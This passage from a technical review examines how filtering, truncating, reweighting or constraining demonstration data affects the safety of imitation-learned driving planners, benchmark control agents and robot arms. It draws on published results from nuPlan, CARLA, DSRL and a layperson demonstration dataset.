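Logs of human driving contain few crashes, so most of the faults to remove are smaller. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) found speeding in more than 10% of the training scenes in nuPlan, a large collection of human driving from four cities. Some scenes also had critically low times to collision, meaning the time until impact if both vehicles keep their current course and speed. Dropping every speeding scene would remove more than a tenth of the data, including anything those drivers did well. Tang and colleagues instead trained their planner to imitate all of the data, then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning. Their reward drops to zero for a collision or for leaving the drivable area, and otherwise depends on comfort, progress and keeping to the speed limit.

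*FeaXDrive2* (2026) filters demonstrations by safety scores, but only where they serve as the correct answer for high-risk scenes. The recorded drive must avoid collisions, stay in the drivable area and keep an adequate time to collision. It must also make at least half as much progress as an existing planner, which rules out drives that are safe only because the car barely moves. Data preparation excluded 2,431 of 85,109 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, but only 25 of them because the demonstration failed this filter. Most of the others had safety failures that didn't fit any of the training categories. Rejecting so few demonstrations can hardly have changed the planner much.

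Selecting difficult scenes may help more. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) cites an earlier experiment that trained a planner on 10% of a dataset, chosen by a model that predicted each scene's difficulty. The planner performed as well as one trained on the full dataset and had significantly fewer collisions. A safety filter, by contrast, is likely to remove a disproportionate number of difficult scenes.

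Researchers sometimes discard dangerous scenes because the sensors measure them badly. For *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021) recorded a person driving a Toyota Prius on a 29-kilometer highway-like road. They removed all lane changes and all samples with no car ahead. They also removed scenes where another car cut in, pulled out or merged, because the radar then switched from one vehicle to another and produced impossible speed estimates.

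The planner therefore had no examples of a gap closing suddenly because another driver cut in. The safety tests couldn't expose this weakness, because the car ahead always drove at a constant speed. In those tests, a planner with safety terms in its loss generally got further than plain behavior cloning before violating a limit, but it still failed in some scenarios with a slow car ahead.

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, removed unsafe starting states from drone recordings of about 1,500 highway drives. Their definition of safety assumes the worst from other drivers, as in reachability analysis, so a driver who follows too closely may already be in an unsafe state. The filter therefore probably removes examples of drivers backing off from a short gap. Even with those starts removed, imitators without a hard safety restriction crashed or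 left the road in 11% to 22% of test runs, while policies restricted to a computed set of safe actions had a measured rate of zero.

Geiger and Straehle also deleted other vehicles once they were behind the simulated car, reasoning that its driver isn't to blame for being rear-ended. This common simplification favors policies that brake too much, because sudden braking can't cause a rear-end collision in the simulation.

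Filtering can also remove unusual driving that is worth keeping. *AXE* (2026), a technical report for a driving challenge, discards clips with unreliable labels, including some where the car leaves the annotated drivable area. These clips may reflect a mapping error or a driver's mistake, but they may also show a driver deliberately swerving around an obstacle, which would be useful to keep.

### Adding constraints instead of filtering

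In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) argue against discarding emergency-braking demonstrations, because they show expert behavior in critical situations. They tested an alternative on a simulated toy car that sometimes meets a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The demonstrator was a program with random disturbances added to its steering and acceleration. When a pedestrian appeared, the program braked at a constant rate chosen at random between 2 and 3 units, but its collision rate was still 18%.

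The training set had 1,000 demonstrations. Instead of removing the bad ones, the researchers added two constraints to the cloning problem. One limits total acceleration, from braking and cornering combined, to 2.5. The other applies whenever a pedestrian is visible:

$$\hat a_k \leq -\frac{v_k^2}{2d_k}.$$

Here $\hat a_k$ is the policy's acceleration at data point $k$, $v_k$ is the speed, and $d_k$ is the free distance to the pedestrian minus a safety margin. This is the stopping-distance formula from the earlier braking example, solved for the braking rate. If a pedestrian appears close to a fast car, the formula requires more braking than the acceleration limit allows, so no policy can satisfy both constraints.

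The method resolves such conflicts by giving the pedestrian constraint priority. Each of 15 training rounds minimizes the imitation loss plus penalties for violations, then adjusts the penalties according to the violations that remain. The penalty coefficient stays at 15 for the pedestrian constraint, but for the acceleration limit it starts at 5 and shrinks every round. For convex problems, Andrews and colleagues prove that this converges to a policy that satisfies the pedestrian constraint, exceeds the acceleration limit as little as that allows, and imitates the expert as closely as those two priorities permit. Neural networks don't strictly meet the proof's assumptions, so an experiment is needed to test whether the method works for them.

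| Driver | Pedestrian collision rate |
|---|---|
| Programmed expert | 18% |
| Policy with priority for the pedestrian constraint | 0% |
| Policy with both constraints at equal priority | 14% |
| Policy with the acceleration limit only | 31% |

Each policy's rate comes from 2,000 test runs, so 0% is still an estimate. The last row shows that a sensible-looking constraint can make a policy more dangerous than its demonstrator. Here, the constraint forbade the hardest braking the expert used.

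The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on filtered demonstrations, so it can't show that constraints work better than filtering. But there is good reason to expect constraints to do better in the hardest cases. The expert never deliberately brakes harder than 3, so when stopping in time requires more than that, the expert fails to stop in every such demonstration and a filter leaves no example to copy. The constraint still pushes the policy to brake harder, up to a cap. Using the constraint requires the distance to the pedestrian at every relevant frame and a braking formula that fits the car, both of which someone must supply.

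### Driving score, infraction penalty and collision rate

Whether a cleaned dataset has produced a safer driver depends partly on the measure. CARLA's main one is the driving score, which for a single route is

$$\text{driving score}=R\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

where $R$ is the share of the route completed, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is a coefficient below 1 for that type. The product is the infraction penalty, and despite the name, a higher value is better. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, give the example of a car that runs two red lights at a coefficient of 0.7 each, for an infraction penalty of $0.7^2=0.49$. If it finishes the route, its driving score is 49%.

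The policy that Li and colleagues trained on infraction-free routes completed 100% of its one-kilometer test routes but had a driving score of only 66.6. Its average infraction penalty was therefore about 0.67, so the policy still committed infractions even though its training data contained no recorded ones.

A car that never moves has a perfect infraction penalty and usually no collisions, but a driving score of zero. A car that often gets stuck can look similarly good on the first two measures. Zhang and colleagues compared two policies trained in the same way from different programmed experts:

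| Expert imitated | Route completion | Infraction penalty | Vehicle collisions per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's rule-based autopilot | 62% | 77% | 0.63 | 43% |
| Expert trained by reinforcement learning | 84% | 76% | 1.36 | 66% |

The first policy got blocked about 19 times per kilometer, largely because of reflections from puddles. It had fewer collisions than the second policy and nearly the same infraction penalty, although collision rates varied widely between runs. Only route completion and the driving score reflect how often it got stuck.

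The driving score has the opposite flaw on long routes, where a car can score higher by stopping early than by finishing. Suppose a car commits one infraction per kilometer, each of which multiplies its score by 0.7. If it finishes a 12-kilometer route, it scores $0.7^{12}$, or 1.4%. If it stops for good after 3 kilometers, it scores $0.25\times0.7^3$, or 8.6%, ignoring any penalty for stopping. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore use a normalized version of the score on CARLA's long validation routes.

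nuPlan's score instead makes progress a condition. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) describes its two parts: multipliers that can halve the score or reduce it to zero, and a weighted set of softer measures. The softer measures are time to collision and route progress, with a weight of 5 each, speed-limit compliance with 4, and comfort with 2. On these alone, a parked car could earn 11 of the 16 points, or 69%. But insufficient progress is also one of the multipliers, along with at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction.

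Collision rates depend on which collisions are counted. *TreeIRL* (2025) counts only those that the car could have avoided by slowing down, roughly the frontal ones. It treats rear collisions as a sign of poor progress, since simulated traffic may run into a car that drives more slowly than the original human did. That is reasonable for assigning blame, but the resulting collision rate doesn't reflect the danger of braking without cause on a real road.

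Reporting several measures together makes this tradeoff visible. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) retrained a driving system in CARLA with an additional 6.5 million steps of data that had more pedestrian encounters. Pedestrian collisions fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 kilometers, and vehicle collisions from 20.6 to 16.0. But the car got blocked in 11.0% of episodes, up from 6.6%, and the 0.03 gain in driving score was not statistically significant. Greater caution probably explains part of the drop in collisions.

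*OnCue* (2026) tests that explanation on a different planner. Adding generated demonstrations of safe responses to ordinary driving logs cut the planner's collision rate by 54.8 percentage points on 484 hazard tests, but the planner also covered less distance. In the tests where it traveled at least as far as a planner trained on logs alone when the hazard was removed, the collision rate still fell by 35.1 points, so slower driving can't fully explain the reduction. Even after the researchers removed training windows in which the car stood still, the planner made less progress. Trimming stationary frames, as Li and colleagues did, therefore doesn't always fix excessive caution.

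## Benchmark control tasks: safe trajectories against safe segments

Simulated control benchmarks let researchers compare policies trained on the same recordings after different edits, which the driving experiments do not do. The most widely used is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a collection of 38 tasks from Liu and colleagues. Its data include a cost for every step, so researchers can filter by episode or segment, or reweight single steps, without labeling by hand.

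### The tasks and the three clones

The tasks come from three simulators. SafetyGymnasium supplies 21 tasks. In 16, a simple robot called Point or Car must reach goals, press buttons, push an object or move in a circle while avoiding hazards. In the other five, a simulated body such as a two-legged walker or a swimmer must move without exceeding a speed limit. BulletSafetyGym adds eight tasks with shorter episodes, and MetaDrive adds nine driving tasks that vary in road difficulty and traffic.

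The demonstrators are trained agents, not people. Liu and colleagues ran several reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, under cost limits that they gradually raised or lowered. They pooled the episodes and removed some of those with nearly the same reward and cost. Each pool therefore mixes episodes from safer and less safe agents, and the share of unsafe episodes depends partly on which ones they removed.

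The standard evaluation trains for three budgets per task (20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere) and averages the normalized costs. This average can hide a violation. A policy with a cost of 30 under each SafetyGymnasium budget has normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. These average 0.875, so the policy counts as safe despite exceeding the strictest budget by half.

Three clones of these data differ only in what they imitate. BC-All imitates everything. BC-Safe imitates the trajectories whose total cost is within the budget, which is whole-trajectory filtering. BC-Safe-Seg imitates only safe segments, wherever they occur. Gong and colleagues used it as a baseline for a method that also trains on unsafe segments. They drew 10,000 pairs of segments at random and scaled the budget to the length of the segment:

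$$\kappa_{\text{seg}}=\kappa\,\frac{L}{T_{\max}},$$

where $L$ is the segment's length and $T_{\max}$ is the longest possible episode. With a budget of 20 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a 64-step segment has a budget of 1.28, so two steps of contact at a cost of 1 each make it unsafe.

### Average results in the three simulators

Gong and colleagues report averages for a representative selection of tasks and results for all 38. Each cell below gives normalized reward, then normalized cost.

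| Tasks | BC-All | BC-Safe | BC-Safe-Seg |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium, 10 selected | 0.34 / 1.90 | 0.27 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 1.20 |
| SafetyGymnasium, all 21 | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.38 / 1.34 |
| BulletSafetyGym, 4 selected | 0.58 / 3.74 | 0.41 / 0.86 | 0.39 / 2.42 |
| BulletSafetyGym, all 8 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.53 / 2.11 |
| MetaDrive, 3 selected | 0.49 / 2.09 | 0.20 / 1.20 | 0.08 / 0.16 |
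| MetaDrive, all 9 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.10 / 0.17 |

In the first two simulators, the segment clone earned about as much reward as BC-Safe but went over budget on average. In the selected MetaDrive tasks, BC-Safe exceeded the budget instead, and the segment clone stayed far below it.

That reversal comes from a single task, MetaDrive's hard road with sparse traffic, where BC-Safe had a normalized cost of 3.25. Its cost was no more than 0.40 on any of the other eight driving tasks. Without that task, its average is 0.24, close to the segment clone's 0.17. The segment clone also received only about half as much reward as BC-Safe, so it probably kept its cost low by making little progress, like the stalled cars in the CARLA results.

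The gap in BulletSafetyGym is also less reliable than it looks from the averages. The segment clone's worst cost there was 5.97, on a task where a drone flies along a course. When Gong and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the safety labels to test robustness to noise, its cost on this task fell to 0.60. Corrupting labels shouldn't make a policy ten times safer, so the 5.97 is probably a fluke of training.

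Counting tasks reduces the influence of such outliers. BC-Safe stayed within budget on 31 of the 38 tasks and BC-Safe-Seg on 21. This comparison still isn't fully controlled. The BC-Safe figures match those Liu and colleagues published earlier, so BC-Safe apparently trained on all the safe trajectories, whereas BC-Safe-Seg had only the safe segments from a random sample.

### Where segment filtering failed

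In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) repeated the comparison on 15 SafetyGymnasium tasks, with five training runs per filter. Each task had one budget, 20 for the five speed-limit tasks and 25 for the ten navigation tasks. BC-Safe stayed within budget on 12 tasks, while BC-Safe-Seg and BC-All each did so on 2. By this count, segment filtering was no better than no filtering.

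The count does not show how sharply the results differed between the two kinds of task. On four of the five speed-limit tasks, segment filtering cut the cost by more than two-thirds. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the cost fell from 106 to 11. On all ten navigation tasks, the segment clone had both a higher cost and a higher reward than BC-All. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, but on CarButton1 the cost rose from 43 to 80.

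The per-task results from Gong and colleagues show a similar split. The table below gives averages of their figures in the rows with three budgets, and of Haroon and Fleming's figures in the rows with one budget.

| Tasks | Budgets | BC-All | BC-Safe | BC-Safe-Seg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (5) | 20, 40, 80 | 6.36 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Speed limit (5) | 20 | 5.14 | 0.69 | 1.11 |
| Goal and Button (8) | 20, 40, 80 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
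| Goal and Button (8) | 25 | 1.90 | 0.78 | 2.33 |

A likely reason is the delay between the harmful action and the recorded harm. When a robot runs too fast, it incurs cost almost at once, so the cost marks the steps where it was speeding. But a robot that turns toward a hazard incurs cost only when it reaches the hazard, so a segment that ends before then counts as safe even though it contains the wrong turn.

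If the harm comes $d$ steps after the harmful action, and segments of length $L>d$ start at random points, a fraction $d/L$ of the segments containing the harmful action end before the harm. In the earlier braking example, the driver's last chance to brake came 13 frames before the collision, so with 30-frame segments, 43% of the segments containing that failure would count as safe. Whole-trajectory filtering removes all of these segments, provided the collision takes the episode over budget.

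Haroon and Fleming explain the failure differently. In their view, safety depends on whole avoidance maneuvers that take many steps, such as slowing down, turning and passing a hazard, and selecting by segment breaks these up. But if a policy acts on the current state alone, selecting by segment affects it only through the state–action pairs that the filter removes.

The segment filter probably removes some useful steps. With a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, a 30-step segment has a scaled budget of 0.75, so a single step of contact discards the whole segment, including the steps in which a careful agent touches a hazard and backs away. BC-Safe keeps those steps as long as the whole episode stays within budget. The segment filter also keeps the safe segments of reckless agents' episodes, which may explain the higher rewards on the navigation tasks.

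### Reweighting single steps

Haroon and Fleming also tested reweighting, on the speed-limit tasks and four of the Goal tasks. They used advantage-weighted regression, which multiplies each step's term in the cloning loss by

$$w=\min\left(e^{A/\beta},\,20\right).$$

The advantage $A$ measures how much the step improved safety according to a value function, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the weights more extreme. The experiments compared a value function learned from comparisons of short clips with two exact ones, one using the simulator's cost at the current step and the other using the discounted sum of future costs.

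The exact values did worse than the learned value, which kept seven of the nine tasks within budget. The exact step cost kept two within budget, and the exact future cost kept one. On HalfCheetah, reweighting by exact step cost gave an average cost of 235, compared with 106 for BC-All, although the runs varied widely.

An exact step cost is a poor guide because it is zero until the violation happens. It may even reward the wrong steps. If $A$ is the change in value over one step, the step on which a violation ends counts as a large improvement. With $\beta=0.1$, that step gets the maximum weight of 20, even though such steps occur only in episodes with violations. The learned value is less precise, but it already falls in the states that lead up to a violation. Haroon and Fleming consider this imprecision essential.

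However, reweighting by the learned value also cut the reward on HalfCheetah from 2,596 to 544, and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, from 993 to 76. The resulting policies were safe largely because they barely performed the task.

The best evidence that whole maneuvers matter comes from a more elaborate version. Haroon and Fleming trained a value function on full cost labels and used a learned model of the robot's motion to score each action by its expected future cost. This accounts for delayed harm and kept four of the five speed-limit tasks and one Goal task within budget. But the other three Goal tasks had costs of about 32 to 50, against a budget of 25. Errors in the motion model may explain some of that excess, so the delay and the loss of whole maneuvers could both contribute.

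Reweighting eventually succeeded on one of those three tasks, PointGoal1. As Haroon and Fleming reduced $\beta$ from 3 to 0.1, the average cost fell from 30.5 to 16.4 and the reward from 17.5 to 10.8. A policy cloned from selected whole trajectories was safer, with a cost of 8.8, but earned a reward of only 7.5. Reweighting was therefore the better choice on this task for someone who only needs to stay within the cost budget. None of the settings they tried worked on CarGoal2 or PointGoal2.

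### The corridor argument

Haroon and Fleming prove that reweighting fails in one simple case. An agent walks down a corridor of $T$ steps. At each step it takes either a safe action, with cost 0, or a risky one, with cost 1, and the budget is zero. The state is just the step number, so it doesn't record earlier choices. A share $q$ of the trajectories comes from an expert who is always safe. The rest come from an agent who acts safely with probability $p$ at each step.

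In the pooled data, the share of safe actions at every step is $\bar p=q+(1-q)p$. If reweighting gives safe actions $W$ times the weight of risky ones, the clone acts safely with probability

$$p'=\frac{\bar p W}{\bar p W+1-\bar p}.$$

With $q=0.2$ and $p=0.7$, $\bar p$ is 76%. A weight ratio of 20 raises $p'$ to 98.4%, but the chance of 1,000 safe steps in a row is still about one in six million. A 99% chance of a fully safe walk would require a ratio of about 31,000, and the required ratio grows in proportion to the corridor's length. Selecting zero-cost trajectories instead leaves only safe actions to imitate, so the clone is perfectly safe if the dataset contains at least one expert trajectory.

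The proof covers only weights above zero. Deleting every risky step would also make the clone perfectly safe, because $W$ would be infinite. Keeping only zero-cost segments, or cutting each trajectory just before its first risky action, would do the same as long as every step still has some data. In the corridor, unlike in the navigation tasks, cost identifies the harmful action immediately. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust mild reweighting over long tasks, but it doesn't explain why segment filtering failed or count against truncation.

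Real states also reflect some consequences of past actions. A robot that has turned toward a hazard is in a different state from one that hasn't, so a weight can favor the better choice. Haroon and Fleming suggest this is why reweighting worked on PointGoal1.

### Selecting trajectories from comparisons and yes-or-no labels

BC-Safe needs a safety label for every trajectory. Haroon and Fleming designed a selection method for cases where nobody can write a cost function but people can judge which of two short clips looks safer. In the experiments, all of these judgments came from the simulator's cost function, so the results don't show how well the method works with human judges.

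The method first learns a value $V(s)$ for every state from 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips. The probability that clip $A$ is the safer one depends on the difference between the clips' total values:

$$P(A\text{ safer than }B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[\sum_{s\in A}V(s)-\sum_{s\in B}V(s)\right]\right)}.$$

If the totals are −2 and −5, for example, the model gives a 95% chance that the first clip is safer. Training adjusts $V$ to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible.

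These judgments constrain only the totals, so many different values for individual states fit them equally well. The method therefore scores each trajectory by the average of $V$ over all its states, which cancels much of the error. This kept eight of nine tasks within budget. Scoring by the worst single state, which lets one badly estimated state ruin a good trajectory's score, kept only four within budget.

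The next step is to decide how many of the top-scoring trajectories to keep. Someone labels 200 randomly chosen trajectories, marking only whether each one went over budget. The method uses these labels to test the top 15% of trajectories by score, then the top 20%, and so on up to the top 70%. Each test checks whether the labels would be unlikely if more than 25% of the selection were unsafe.

Suppose a selection contains $n$ trajectories, of which $\ell$ have labels and $x$ of those are unsafe. The smallest number of unsafe trajectories that breaks the 25% limit is $U=\lfloor 0.25n\rfloor+1$. If the selection contained exactly that many, the chance of finding $x$ or fewer among the labeled ones would be

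$$p_{\text{test}}=\sum_{j=0}^{x}\frac{\binom{U}{j}\binom{n-U}{\ell-j}}{\binom{n}{\ell}}.$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, like cards from a deck. A selection passes if $p_{\text{test}}$ is at most 0.1. The method stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed.

For a small example, take a pool of 100 trajectories with 40 random labels and test the top 20, 30 and 40.

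| Selection | Labels in it | Unsafe labels | Unsafe trajectories that break the limit | $p_{\text{test}}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0.024 | Pass |
| Top 30 | 12 | 1 | 8 | 0.073 | Pass |
| Top 40 | 16 | 3 | 11 | 0.261 | Fail |

If six of the top 20 trajectories were unsafe, labeling eight at random would miss all six with probability $\binom{14}{8}/\binom{20}{8}=3003/125970$, or about 2.4%. The method also certifies the top 30. It rejects the top 40, even though only 3 of the 16 labeled trajectories (19%) are unsafe, because a selection with 11 unsafe trajectories would yield three or fewer in a sample of 16 about a quarter of the time.

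If the first selection fails, the method certifies nothing. It instead makes a cautious estimate of the share of safe trajectories in the pool, keeps that share of the pool by taking the top scorers, and reports the result as uncertified. More labels won't help if every candidate selection is more than 25% unsafe. On PointGoal1, where clean selections exist, 200 labels lead to a certificate about two-thirds of the time, and Haroon and Fleming calculate that 360 would raise this to 90%.

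The method has at most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate, but more than 10% of the certificates it issues can be false. On PointGoal2, about 5% of random draws of 200 labels led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were false. On PointGoal1, only 7% of certificates were false. A certificate is trustworthy mainly on tasks where the method would usually grant one, and the same 200 labels can be used to estimate roughly how often it would.

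### Results and matched-size controls

The method certified a selection on 4 of the 15 tasks and used an uncertified one on the other 11. Policies cloned from these selections stayed within budget on 12 tasks, as many as BC-Safe achieved with a label on every trajectory. Some of these policies accomplished very little. On PointButton1, the new method's policy counted as a success under the budget criterion, but its average reward was −0.10, compared with 1.59 for BC-Safe and 7.45 for BC-All.

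Most of the benefit seems to come from selecting whole trajectories, regardless of how they are scored. When Haroon and Fleming trained a classifier on only the 200 yes-or-no labels, policies cloned from the trajectories it chose stayed within budget on 11 tasks. Using clip comparisons instead raised this to 12 tasks and left the 200 labels free for checking the selection.

Any filter also shrinks the dataset, which could change the policy by itself. To check for this, Haroon and Fleming cloned other selections with the same number of trajectories as the truly safe subset:

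| Selection | Tasks within budget, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Random trajectories | 1 |
| Highest reward | 0 |
| Lowest reward | 8 |

A smaller dataset alone therefore doesn't make a clone safe. Picking low-reward trajectories helps on several navigation tasks, where higher reward comes with higher risk, but it fails on four of the five speed-limit tasks. The segment filter has no comparable controls, so its poor results could be partly due to the number or variety of steps it kept.

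How clean the data must be also depends on the learner. Haroon and Fleming gave their certified selections to the Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs. Trained on the full data, it exceeded the budget by nearly half on CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. Trained on selections from the four certified tasks, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs. When Haroon and Fleming raised the permitted unsafe share from 25% to 40%, the sequence model was safe on only 14 of 24 selections, while ordinary clones were safe on 22. A clone imitates a minority of unsafe trajectories only in proportion to their number, but a model given a high target reward may imitate them more, because risky episodes often earn more reward.

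### Clean data and unsafe policies

In Swimmer, one of the speed-limit tasks, cloning produced unsafe policies even when most or all of the training data was safe. BC-Safe trained only on trajectories within the cost budget of 20, but its average cost was 37. The new method's selection was 14.5% unsafe, well under the 25% limit, and its clone's average cost was 59.

A policy cloned from safe trajectories can still be unsafe, partly because the label is all-or-nothing. A Swimmer trajectory with a cost of 19 counts as safe under the budget of 20, so a clone of many such trajectories has almost no room for error. Cloning errors also compound. In Haroon and Fleming's version of the quadratic bound, an average cloning error of one in 100,000 allows up to 20 units of extra cost, the entire budget, over 1,000 steps that cost at most 1 each.

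Selecting too little data may have made the errors worse. A larger, also mostly safe selection based on the same scores produced a Swimmer clone with an average cost of 15. This explanation is tentative because Swimmer's results vary a lot between runs and selections. Across the 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming compared 235 selections with the clones trained on them. After adjusting for differences between tasks, the unsafe share of a selection explained about 41% of the variation in cost.

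The lowest-reward selection for HalfCheetah is a more extreme case. Its trajectories had an average cost of 40, compared with 115 for the whole pool, but a clone trained on them had a cost of 109. Haroon and Fleming say this is because low-reward trajectories contain incoherent behavior that a clone fails to reproduce.

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the value of a margin with a simplified driving task that penalizes speeds above 10. A model trained only on trajectories at the limit kept exceeding it, while a model also trained on slower trajectories stayed below it.

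The full method begins with whole-trajectory filtering and then changes the labels for how much cost remains in an episode. If the budget is 20 and a trajectory has a total cost of 5, the method adds the unused 15 to every label. Every safe trajectory then starts with the full budget of 20, the same input the model will get when it runs. This policy stayed within budget on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks. The method changes the model as well as the data, so the result doesn't isolate the improvement from filtering.

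Haroon and Fleming conclude that no selection works on PointButton2 and PointCircle2. Even with the truly safe trajectories, BC-Safe had average costs of 33 and 44 on these tasks, above the budget of 25. But in their supplementary results, selections by classifiers trained on 100 labels led to average costs of 24.5 on PointButton2 and 21.5 on PointCircle2, and with 400 labels the PointCircle2 figure fell to 12.8. These averages come from three runs each and rise and fall as the number of labels changes, so luck may account for them. Still, they suggest that a good selection exists on these tasks but is hard to find.

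### How far the results apply to truncation

Neither Gong and colleagues nor Haroon and Fleming tested truncation. Unlike truncation, the segment filter selects segments from anywhere in an episode by the cost within each one, and leaves no margin before the harm. It keeps many segments leading up to an accident that a well-placed cut would remove, as well as later segments that truncation would discard. Its poor results on navigation tasks are therefore mainly a reason to avoid cutting too late.

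Like segment filtering, truncation has the weakness of keeping the early behavior of reckless agents. If an agent speeds past hazards for 400 steps before hitting one, nearly all of those steps stay in the dataset. Whole-trajectory filtering removes them, which is a considerable advantage on DSRL. The agents there were trained under different cost limits, so an over-budget episode is good evidence that the agent was careless from the start.

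The advantage would be smaller if all the demonstrators were equally careful. Suppose the corridor has no expert, and every agent takes a risky action 1% of the time. Only about 4 in 100,000 trajectories would be safe for all 1,000 steps, so a dataset of 10,000 would probably contain none, and whole-trajectory filtering would leave nothing to train on. Truncation would keep about 99 steps per trajectory on average, but hardly any of them would come from late in the corridor. A group of human demonstrators could resemble either case, depending on whether a few people cause most of the accidents.

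DSRL's definition of harm also suits truncation poorly. A budget of 25 allows many small violations, so an episode can exceed it without any single action making the episode unsafe. If a robot touches something every 20 steps, cutting before the first contact keeps less than 2% of a 1,000-step episode. Truncation makes more sense when harm is rare and severe, such as a collision that ends the drive.

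DSRL's step costs would still make a direct test easy. Researchers could train one clone on the BC-Safe data alone and others on the same data plus the beginnings of over-budget episodes, cut at various margins before the first violation. If delay is the main problem, short margins should suffice on the speed-limit tasks and longer ones should help on the navigation tasks. If the agents' carelessness matters more, the added beginnings should raise the clones' cost at every margin.

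## Robot arms taught by ordinary users: removing only the faulty part

A beginner teaching a household robot by remote control can do most of a task well and spoil one part of it. *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* (Sojib and Begum, 2024) gives the examples of a user who slams the refrigerator door while showing the robot how to fetch the milk, and another who opens the gripper too early and breaks the object. On the benchmark control tasks, cloning safe segments was more dangerous than cloning safe trajectories, but trained agents can supply thousands of episodes to replace any that are discarded. A person recording by hand gets tired, so a whole demonstration thrown away for one bad moment is harder to replace.

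### The errors beginners make

To study such errors, Sojib and Begum collected Layman V1.0, a dataset of 1,200 demonstrations from 15 people aged 18 to 30 with no robotics experience. The participants controlled an arm by rotating an Android phone. The three simulated tasks were lifting a block (Lift), moving a can to a corner (Can) and fitting a nut over a peg (Square). The two tasks on a real Sawyer arm were closing a drawer and moving a spoon from a holder into a coffee cup.

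In some recordings the participant struggled with the controls but finished the task, and in others they failed. Some people knocked the spoon holder out of place but still got the spoon into the cup, so selecting recordings by task success would keep these faulty ones. For comparison with an earlier dataset, the researchers also recorded deliberate errors, mostly by an expert, such as throwing the spoon onto the table.

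Sojib and Begum then trained a cloning policy with short-term memory on good demonstrations only, and again after replacing a fifth of them with faulty ones. The table gives the policy's success rates.

| Task | No faulty demonstrations | 20% clumsy but successful | 20% failed | 20% deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 99% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| Can | 69% | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Square | 57% | 25% | 23% | 45% |
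| Drawer (real arm) | 100% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Spoon (real arm) | 100% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

A clone that reproduced the faulty behavior only in proportion to that behavior's share of the data would lose about a fifth of its successes. Most of the losses from beginners' errors are larger, and on the real arm they are nearly total. The real-arm success rates are all multiples of 10%, so each may come from as few as ten trials, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 100% to 0%.

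Deliberate errors did less damage than genuine ones on four of the five tasks. Experiments with staged mistakes may therefore understate the problem.

Sojib and Begum cite earlier work in which inefficient but successful human demonstrations made a policy more robust because the detours covered more states.

### BED: discarding whole demonstrations without labels

Behavior Cloning for Error Discovery (BED), the method that Sojib and Begum propose, finds faulty demonstrations without anyone labeling them. It assumes that correct demonstrations outnumber faulty ones and that they resemble each other more. It trains a policy and a weight $w_i$ for each demonstration at the same time, by minimizing

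$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\big(c\,e_i+q\,\lVert Z-z_i\rVert\big)+k\Big(mN-\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\Big)^2 .$$

Here $e_i$ is the policy's average squared error in predicting the actions of demonstration $i$. The vector $z_i$ describes the demonstration's path through the network's internal features, with all paths stretched to a common length, and $Z$ is the weighted average path. The user supplies $m$, the expected share of good demonstrations. The constants $c$, $q$ and $k$ set the importance of each term.

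Training starts with every weight at 0.5. For each batch of demonstrations, the algorithm adjusts the policy and the weights to reduce the loss, then clips the weights to between 0 and 1. After each pass through the data, it recomputes the average path. It stops when the number of weights that round to 1 equals $mN$, or when it reaches the training time limit. It then uses the rounded weights to choose which demonstrations to keep.

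The derivative of the loss shows why the weights separate. Writing $d_i$ for the whole bracket in the first sum, and treating the average path as fixed,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=d_i-2k\Big(mN-\sum_j w_j\Big).$$

A demonstration's weight rises when its inconsistency $d_i$ is below the second term, which acts as a threshold, and falls when $d_i$ is above it. With 100 demonstrations, $m=0.8$ and $k=1$, the weights initially sum to 50, so the threshold is $2\times(80-50)=60$. As the weights grow, the threshold drops until the most inconsistent demonstrations are above it and their weights fall to 0.

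On datasets where a fifth of the demonstrations were failed attempts, BED gave these results:

| Task | Failed demonstrations BED missed | Policy success before BED | Policy success after BED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1 of 20 | 71% | 90% |
| Can | 4 of 30 | 59% | 67% |
| Square | 7 of 20 | 23% | 52% |
| Drawer | 2 of 14 | 0% | 100% |
| Spoon | 1 of 20 | 20% | 100% |

An older method, which gives more weight to steps where the demonstrator took the most common action, did no better than 22% on any task. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Sojib and Begum didn't tune this method and its policy had no memory. But they point out that weighting by the majority action can fail when a confused beginner returns to the same state several times and does the wrong thing each time, because wrong actions then outnumber right ones there.

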